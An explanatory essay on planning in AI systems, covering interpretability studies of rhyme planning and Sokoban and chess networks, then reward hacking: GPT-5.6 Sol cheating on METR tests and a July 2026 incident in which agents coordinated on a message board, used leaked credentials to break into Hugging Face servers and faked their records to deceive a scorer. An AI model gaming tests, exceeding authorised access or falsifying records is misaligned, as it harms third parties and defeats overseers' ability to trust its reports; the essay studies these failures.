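Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could do this by improvising, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or by picking the last word first and writing a line that leads to it. The researchers expected the model to improvise.

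To study the model's internal computation, the researchers trained a second network to imitate some of its layers using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. The researchers then traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit". The trace only suggests a mechanism, so they tested it by turning features up or down in the original model.

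The trace showed that, at the line break after "grab it", features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it to fit. The "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like" in the original line, through features that are active before comparisons.

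The researchers also inserted words by activating features taken from other poems. They activated a feature for "green" at different points in the text, and this changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This line makes sense but doesn't rhyme. The model wrote towards the inserted word even though the purpose of choosing an ending in advance is to rhyme.

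Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore had candidate endings and a target that shaped the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues regard the alternatives as a sign of planning. They did not show that the model predicts a whole line for each candidate and compares the results, as WebDreamer does with web pages.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may have written the others without planning ahead, or the second network may have missed the relevant features. That network reproduces the original imperfectly and does not explain how the model directs its attention between tokens. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose to present their successes, so the poem shows that this kind of planning can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

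### Other models, other strategies

A probe (a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity) may be able to predict what a model will write even when the model hasn't planned it. For example, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 will probably write 8 and 10 next, with no need to plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore separates representations that a probe can detect from places where changing the activity changes what the model writes.

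Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" early, but it can write "is" without that representation, so the second condition wouldn't be met.

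Researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model has to have "accountant" ready before it can choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, making such features five times as active made "an" much more likely.

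Couplets were harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model found a rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They then removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, and had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered line to lead up to that rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more easily there, but it did about equally well with both lines. These models mostly retrieve the rhyme sound near the end of the line, although the larger ones sometimes prepare for a short phrase such as "in the night".

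In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. When it had to write code to sort pairs by their second element, a feature for the "1" that selects that element was active several tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket too soon and the program failed.

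Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma had solved. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, the base model was preparing both a correct formula and a wrong one, and it reached the correct answer when the researchers suppressed the wrong one. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. This resembles the findings on short runs of outcome-based training, though the sample is small and includes only tasks the tuned model had solved.

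Models may commonly prepare a word in advance. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used simpler steering methods on many models and could change both the rhymes and the answers to questions.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage more planning than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model reads the correct text even after a wrong prediction, so it never has to continue from its own misplaced "a". In reinforcement learning, it continues from its own text, and a poor early choice can make it lose the reward. Their experiments did not test this idea.

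### Plans in a Sokoban network

Better evidence of planning comes from a much smaller network that learned to play Sokoban entirely from rewards. In this game, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the network, which was trained on 250 million moves and has no separate world model. It has a block of memory cells for each square of the 8 × 8 grid and updates them three times before each move.

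The researchers required three kinds of evidence. They first trained probes to predict, from the network's memory for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about its future moves.

The researchers then watched the predicted routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network sometimes dropped a short, blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

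Finally, they changed the routes. If g is the activity at a square and w is the direction that a probe associates with "push right", the probe's score for that answer is w·g. Adding w to the activity raises the score to

w·(g + w) = w·g + ‖w‖²

The researchers used this to erase a short route and suggest the start of a longer one on 200 specially designed levels of each type. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they used directions from untrained probes.

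| Network layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent usually followed the altered plan to the end. Results for the random probes varied widely, but the trained probes did better in every layer. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from individual examples. Still, this experiment addresses whether an agent uses its predictions to choose what to do, which the theorem about agents and world models leaves open.

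### Look-ahead in a chess network

An earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), found look-ahead in a network that had learned differently. The network suggests moves for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The full program also runs a tree search, but the researchers switched that off. This version of the network had learned by imitating the results of tree searches run by an earlier version, so it learned from a planner's output and not directly from winning and losing.

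Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with one winning line of at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They changed each position slightly so that the best move was different. Then they copied the network's activity from the changed position into its processing of the original, one square at a time. If copying a square's activity disrupted the network's choice of move, that square held information the network needed.

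In one of the middle layers, disrupting the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Disrupting the most important of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, would reduce it only to about 37%. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

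In the Sokoban study, the researchers could install a different plan and watch the agent carry it out. The chess study showed that information about a future move affects the present one, which is evidence of look-ahead but not of a search through alternatives. It used only 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, ones that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so the results don't describe Leela's play in general.

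*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found signs that the network considers several lines of play and processes board states up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position. But looking ahead doesn't guarantee a good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead.

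### Games with no instructions

Researchers can't yet trace most of what happens inside the largest language models, so much of the evidence about their planning comes from behaviour. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The player must find out what each action does, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all the games. A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

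Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, when the benchmark was released in March 2026, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the Standard harness. This harness gives every company's model the same interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves.

Astra's notes contained recognisable parts of a planner. It wrote down where objects were, how they behaved and what to do next, in its own shorthand. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Astra was a language model with no separate planner, but in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, it could also write and run code, and while playing it wrote models of the games, search algorithms and planners. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program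 to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to model the patrols, and it checked their predictions against what happened.

### What the harness contributes

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context. The harness carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9%. The table shows its scores by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

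| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness raised the score by 36 to 80 points, depending on the effort setting. Within the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affected the score. Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping the earlier conversation.

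Neither ARC-AGI-3 harness does any of the planning, unlike AlphaProof's search program, which chooses which branches to explore, or WebDreamer's program, which compares predicted results. The Provider Adapter supplies memory, which every part of a planner needs on a long task. If a model has to reconstruct its understanding of a game from brief notes at every turn, small mistakes add up, as they do over a long session in a simulator. Token use fits this explanation, since Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on games it solved with both harnesses.

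Memory doesn't explain the whole result either. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the effect of similar changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With those changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Sol's score on the Standard harness as 7.8%. Three times that is still less than 25%, so Astra must be much better at using what it remembers. TNW also warns against comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, as many reports did, because the scores come from different harnesses.

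After Astra's release, Strands Agents claimed that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in Strands' own open-source harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The developer reported this figure for its own product, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence. A model's score in one harness can greatly understate what it can do in another, and a developer can substantially improve a system's planning without retraining the model.

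### Planning ability and lasting goals

A system can plan without having a lasting goal, meaning one that it keeps pursuing from one task to the next. A car's route planner, for example, can find a route to any address but has no preference among them. Neither the poem nor the games provide evidence of a lasting goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku's target applied to only one line of verse, and Astra inferred a new goal for each game. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world.

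Evidence of a lasting goal would have to show the same objective influencing behavior in unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues came closer to such evidence with a different model, which researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. When a user asked for a poem, the model tended to add a verse about its own writing, and suppressing the features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, it urged the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples, and suppressing the same features cut this to 6%.

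Even this model was partly following habits. When it recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features that training had tied to chocolate. The experiment shows that training can produce a disposition that affects many tasks and that researchers can sometimes find it, but it doesn't show that models without such training have one.

However, a system can cause harm without a lasting goal. The robot that blocks the stop button does so only to earn 10 points in a single run, and reward hacking likewise requires only an objective that lasts until the end of the task. Better memory lets a model pursue such an objective over longer tasks, which gives it more opportunity to find a plan its developers did not intend.

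## Reward hacking in trained agents: a controlled experiment and the July 2026 incident

Language models trained on outcomes now fail in ways similar to Armstrong's robot, which blocked a camera to collect extra reward. They cheat on tests, and in some experiments models that learn to cheat also misbehave in other ways. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers while looking for a way to fool a scoring program. It is harder to establish whether the agents did this because they pursue a score, as a planner does.

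### One test, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

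METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. It defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
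|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The same attempts can give very different results depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the four cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so these tasks could be longer than the time horizon, equal to it or well within it.

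METR considers none of the three figures robust. It thinks Sol's abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, so the 270-hour figure is weak evidence of how much work the model can do. The standard method could also underestimate Sol's abilities, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks if it had not cheated.

The spread does show that the model got high scores on many of the longest and most informative tasks without doing them as intended. A model that only occasionally took shortcuts on easy tasks would have roughly the same time horizon under all three rules. But the spread doesn't show why the model cheats, and METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often it does.

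### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Cheating on a coding test does little harm by itself. The greater concern is that it could lead to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in the company's own production training environments had led to such misalignment.

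*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared several training runs, some of which learned to reward hack. In those runs, scores on tests of misalignment clearly rose at about the time the hacking began, with no such rise in the other runs. The timing suggests that hacking caused the rise, but some other difference between the runs could have caused both.

A countermeasure called inoculation prompting gives stronger evidence about the cause. During training, the researchers added prompts that presented hacking as acceptable. These models also learned to hack but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never hacked. So hacking alone was not enough to produce the wider misbehaviour, and the context in which a model learned to hack made a large difference. A likely reason is that cheating with permission does not teach a model to disregard what people want, as cheating against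 instructions does.

The researchers then tried to get the same protection without the prompts. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained a model on synthetic documents meant to instil the belief that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief when asked directly, defended it in debate and under adversarial prompting, and judged its own hacking more favourably, but the training did not prevent the emergent misalignment. A model's stated opinion of hacking is therefore a poor guide to how hacking will change its behaviour.

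Even the successful countermeasure may protect less than it seems to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that only certain contexts trigger it. For example, a model might pass ordinary test questions but still misbehave when a request resembles the environment where it learned to cheat.

### Impossible tasks and a shared message board

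The July incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit security flaws. Each task gives an agent a target program with a specified vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified vulnerability does not give access to the flag.

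Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a software service that the agents shared. Others found it and replied. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board.

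Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent got its flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript showed that it had already seen its flag. Much of their work on the board then went into finding a way to deceive this imagined check.

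Like Armstrong's robot, the agents planned around their overseer, but the robot's model of its overseer was correct and theirs was wrong. As a result, they did far more damage than they would have done with a correct model.

Some agents thought they might learn how the scorer worked from records on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The attack started the next day. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% soon joined, and about 700 agents took part in total. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents stopped suddenly early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging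 Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but researchers had not deliberately built either model to misbehave.

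The 1,200 agents on the board were a small part of the experiment, and agents with impossible tasks were especially likely to find the board. But some of the other agents appear to have cheated too. When the investigators sampled other entries that agents had left in the same part of the service, more than 90% were related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's apparent reasons for joining, allowing more than one per agent.

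| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason appeared to be understanding the scorer for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also warn that many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help, and joined in the hope of finding something useful to share.

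Agents regularly wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another avoided actions that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them tried.

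The agents also put a lot of effort into falsifying their own records. At least 96 transcripts contain commands or outputs that an agent faked. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the stated purpose was nearly always to deceive the automated scorer. Agents often wrote about avoiding automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people.

Some agents weighed their options much as a planner would. One had prepared an experiment that might have revealed more about the scorer but could have ruined its own submission. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and put the risk of failure at perhaps more than 20%, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting. In its written reasoning, the agent predicted the results of keeping or removing the experiment and compared their effects on its score.

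Other agents volunteered for tests that the group needed but that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Coordinating agents recruited those that had little computing budget left or were already "poisoned". One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, noted that its own prospects might already be near zero, and concluded "Sacrifice rational." Agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any agents trying to benefit from the group without contributing.

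### Reward, habit or instruction

The simplest explanation is that these models pursue reward. Training scored them on results, so they learned to seek a good score by whatever means worked. This fits the agents' intense interest in the scorer and explains why they continued after concluding that their tasks were impossible. It fits the sacrifices less well. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to give it up for others, although a "poisoned" agent may have had little to lose.

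Alex Turner, a safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, disputed the theory behind this explanation in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that in methods such as PPO, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not involve any thought about reward. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training reinforces its routines for recognising and collecting rubbish. The robot could later learn that a person presses a button to deliver the reward, but its training has not reinforced pressing that button.

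The mathematics supports him. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, belongs to the same family, and for each answer y it changes the weights roughly in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(y)

where A is the advantage and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in weight space that raises the answer's probability fastest. The score affects only A, which sets the size and sign of the change. The network never receives the score as an input. If two scoring programs gave the same scores to every answer produced during training, they would produce the same model, even if one rewarded honest work and the other could be fooled in a way that no answer happened to try.

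Turner also answers the objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want it. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it, such as a clean floor. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but it did not produce people who care above all about maximising it.

Turner restricts his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which limits how far it applies to hybrid systems. A program that searches for the highest-scoring answer, as in best-of-n sampling, does optimise that score, whatever its language model has learned. Turner also revised part of his argument in a follow-up on his website. He concedes that a language model has already learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it can have thoughts about how to get reward, and training can strengthen them.

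Impossible training tasks could have this effect. Suppose that 70% of the tasks are solvable, and that a model succeeds on 60% of those whether it thinks about the task itself or about how the scorer will judge it. On the impossible tasks, thinking about the task never succeeds, while thinking about the scorer leads to a successful cheat 20% of the time. The overall success rate is then 42% for thinking about the task and 48% for thinking about the scorer. All of the difference comes from the impossible tasks, which developers did not mean to include. GRPO would amplify this difference, because a rare success in a group of failures gets a large advantage.

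According to OpenAI's report, an agent in a training task on 8 May had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. In another training task on 12 May, an agent needed a protein database it could not access, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, a third agent that needed the same file searched Hugging Face using exposed credentials. OpenAI says the research agents that set up the July message board had trained while an earlier one existed. Habit is therefore a plausible explanation for the message board, the search for credentials and the choice of Hugging Face. The report does not establish that any of these actions earned a reward in May.

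However, a habit would have to be very general to explain everything the agents did in July. They organised hundreds of other agents, invented new techniques and reasoned about a scorer that did not exist. If training reinforced something like "find any way to pass", repeating that habit differs little in practice from pursuing a score.

The agents may also have taken an instruction too far, since they had been told to capture a flag and kept trying. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI has also described its models as trying to solve the evaluation. The agents may have treated requests on the message board as further instructions, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents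 in some situations.

However, the original instructions ruled out other methods, and the agents discussed this restriction at length. An agent that wanted to give its user a working exploit would also gain nothing by faking the record of one. Taking an instruction too far may explain why so many agents joined when others asked them to, but it doesn't explain what the group was trying to achieve.

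### The same model as a research assistant

GPT-5.6 Sol also helped investigate the attack. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in free credits on Sol agents, which read transcripts, traced messages and picked out passages for people to check. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators say they could not have covered them in the time available without this help.

Sol had ordinary faults as an assistant. It missed a lot of data when preparing one chart, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading label. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

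This helpfulness counts against the idea that these models are hostile in general, and so does some of the agents' conduct on the message board. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. But we can't tell from good conduct on ordinary work which explanation is right. When a task is possible and the user can see the result, honest work is usually the easiest way to get a good score, so a model that pursues scores would behave much like one that aims to help.

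### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions when the score and the task come apart.

| Situation | If the model pursues the score | If it repeats rewarded habits | If it over-extends instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solvable task that cannot earn a score | Loses interest | Works as usual | Works as usual |
| An impossible task where the user wants an honest report, which earns no points | Cheats | Cheats if similar cheating paid off in training | Reports that the task is impossible |
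| An unfamiliar task where only a new kind of cheating earns points | Looks for a way to cheat | Rarely finds one | Stops if the instructions clearly forbid it |

Turner (TurnTrout) proposes a strict version of such a test. He would accept that he was wrong if an ordinary reinforcement learning run produced a system that, more than 70% of the time and in many different settings, chose to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without the reward. The system would also have to interfere with the reward process itself, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. He calls this reward optimisation and distinguishes it from specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. As evidence for his view, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to alter its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of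 33,000 trials.

The July agents meet part of this standard, since they tried to deceive what they took to be the scoring process. But many of them had no way to complete their task, so they did not face the choice that Turner describes. The poisoned agents whose tasks were possible would be more informative, because they could still do the work properly but expected to fail whatever they did. If most of them abandoned the work, that would be evidence that they had cared about the score.

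A model's statements about its motives can't establish whether it values reward for its own sake. Turner points out that when a model writes about getting a higher reward, it may just mean doing well, may be copying how AIs talk in its training text, or may want the reward as a means to something else.

Training records could provide more evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI could compare versions of a model from before and after the May tasks, or repeat the training without the impossible ones. If the cheating largely disappeared, that would favour an explanation based on what training had rewarded, and the choices in the table could then show whether the model had learned a few habits or a general pursuit of the score. Developers could also train one copy of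 a base model on outcomes and another only for conversation, then give both the same choices. None of these tests can currently be run on the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted its own researchers' access.

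## What the cases share, and whether the shift has begun

The table compares the systems from the previous sections, including two planners that contain no language model. "In use" means while the system is working on a task.

| System | Objective | World model | Search | What developers trained on outcomes | Readable steps? | When it plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC (no language model) | Distance to a goal image | Separate learned network | Separate program | Nothing | No | In use |
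| DeepSeek-R1 | Score for correct answers, in training only | None trained as such | Retries in its own text | The whole model | Mostly | In its text, if at all |
| AlphaProof | Shortest proof that Lean accepts | Lean itself | Separate tree search | Policy and value network | Yes | Both in training and in use |
| WebDreamer | The user's instruction | A language model's written predictions | Separate program, usually one action ahead | No part of the planner | Yes | In use |
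| Qwen-AgentWorld as a simulator | Task reward for the agent practising in it | Separate language model | The agent's trial and error | The agent | Yes, the predictions | Simulated practice in training |
| Qwen-AgentWorld's combined model | The task in its prompt | Same network as the agent | Occasional look-ahead in its text | Accuracy of its predictions | Partly | Sometimes in use |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing couplets | A rhyming word | No evidence of one | Candidate words inside the network | Unknown | Only with interpretability tools | In use |
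| Sokoban network (no language model) | Game reward, in training only | Predicted routes inside the network | Revision of those routes | The whole network | Only with probes | In use |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | A goal it infers for each game | Its notes and, in one harness, its programs | Its text and programs | OpenAI has not published details | Notes yes, hidden reasoning no | In use |
| The July 2026 agents | The flag, and passing an imagined check | Written beliefs about the scorer | Written comparison of options | The model, on agent tasks | Yes, though agents faked some records | In use |

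Only AlphaProof and WebDreamer have all four parts of a planning agent as identifiable components: an objective, a model that predicts the effects of actions, a program that compares alternatives, and a value estimate. The other systems have acquired different parts. DeepSeek-R1 gained an objective but was not trained to predict the effects of actions. Qwen-AgentWorld learned to predict those effects, but no program uses its predictions to compare alternatives.

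Outcome-based training and planning don't always go together. V-JEPA 2-AC plans without any outcome-based training, while R1 had a lot of it and has no separate planner. Using "reinforcement learning" as a synonym for "planning agent" would misclassify both systems.

Planning can also move from one part of a system to another. AlphaProof searches with a separate program, but stronger models do much of the same work in their own text. DreamerV3 and PaW use prediction to train the agent, but the trained agent acts without simulating future steps. Planning becomes harder to inspect when it moves from a program into text, and harder still when it moves into the network.

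The number of parts a system has is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. WebDreamer has all four parts but looks only one click ahead on a shopping site, while the July agents broke into another company's servers without a separate planner. Ability, memory and network access mattered more than having all four parts.

### Four meanings of "paradigm shift"

People who disagree about whether AI is moving from language models to planning agents often mean different things by the question.

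If the shift means a change in architecture, it has hardly begun. R1 and the other language models in the table still generate one token at a time, and the search programs and harnesses are built around them. Steven Byrnes would count only a change bigger than the one from recurrent networks to transformers, the design behind today's language models. V-JEPA 2 is a real departure, but it is still a research system.

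The training signal has clearly changed. Before o1, developers mainly used reinforcement learning to make language models helpful and polite. Since 2024 they have also used it to make models better at solving problems. The size of the change is uncertain, because R1's outcome-based training used only a few per cent as much computing power as its pretraining, and the leading American companies don't publish their figures.

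The most disputed question is whether the source of ability has changed. Studies of short training runs on small models suggest that most of the ability comes from pretraining. They provide much less evidence about large models that learn to carry out hundreds of actions in sequence.

The typical failures have changed too. A model that has only learned from text tends to repeat people's mistakes or make up plausible facts. Planning agents are known for reaching a high score in ways their designers did not intend, and GPT-5.6 Sol and the July agents did this often enough to spoil a measurement and cause a security breach. The older failures still occur, and researchers still don't know whether the agents were pursuing a score or repeating habits.

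The shift has therefore begun in the training signal and in failures, but not in architecture. This can be true even if pretraining still supplies nearly all of a model's abilities, because a small amount of selection can change which ones the model uses.

### Demski's case against o1

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) that OpenAI's first reasoning model was a step in the wrong direction. Earlier language models had absorbed many human concepts from text. GPT-4 didn't count killing all life as a success when someone asked it for a plan to eliminate cancer, and when it appeared to be helping with a tax return, it basically was. Demski says he would have expected this to be harder to achieve.

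He also thinks these learned concepts are only rough copies of human ones. A system that optimises hard for a rough copy of "helpful" will find the places where the copy is wrong. Outcome-based training adds this kind of optimisation, so in his view it brings back the old problem of specifying exactly what one wants.

Demski also worries about the written reasoning. Outcome-based training can reward an early token for a success that comes thousands of tokens later. Any phrase that helps the model reach the answer becomes more likely, whether or not the model uses it the way a reader would understand it. Demski writes that a model could in principle learn a new internal language this way.

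One commenter on his post ranked four designs from safest to most dangerous:

1. a pretrained model with light further training, inside elaborate software
2. a model trained to reason at length, with measures to keep its reasoning faithful, such as a program that paraphrases it
3. a model trained to reason at length without such measures
4. a model that carries its reasoning forward as arrays of numbers instead of words

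The commenter expected the most dangerous designs to be the most capable, and predicted that companies would work their way down the list.

Another commenter doubted that outcome-based training would produce agents that seek power. The commenter argued that training on goals that take a year or more, with no feedback along the way, would need too much time and compute, so systems with more frequent feedback would win out. Frequent feedback, in the commenter's view, keeps an agent's goals close to its task. Demski replied that training on much shorter tasks already goes in the wrong direction, such as using tree search to help train a model on complete formal proofs. The commenter noted that chess programs have long been superhuman without seeking power outside the game. Demski answered that language models have far more contact with the real world than chess programs do.

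The cases partly support each of them. AlphaProof, which DeepMind had announced a few months earlier, was already close to Demski's example, and its planning stayed inside Lean just as a chess program's stays on the board. But the training tasks that OpenAI has described for the July agents, such as filling in a spreadsheet, were far shorter than a year. Agents trained on these short tasks still attacked real servers once they could reach the internet.

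Models' written reasoning has stayed more readable than Demski feared. R1-Zero mixed languages and Astra wrote its notes in shorthand, but investigators could follow much of what the July agents wrote, including their plans to deceive the scorer. A developer could test Demski's view by giving copies of one model increasing amounts of outcome-based training. The results would count against it if the copies with more training cheated no more than the copy with the least, and their written reasoning still accurately described how they reached their answers.

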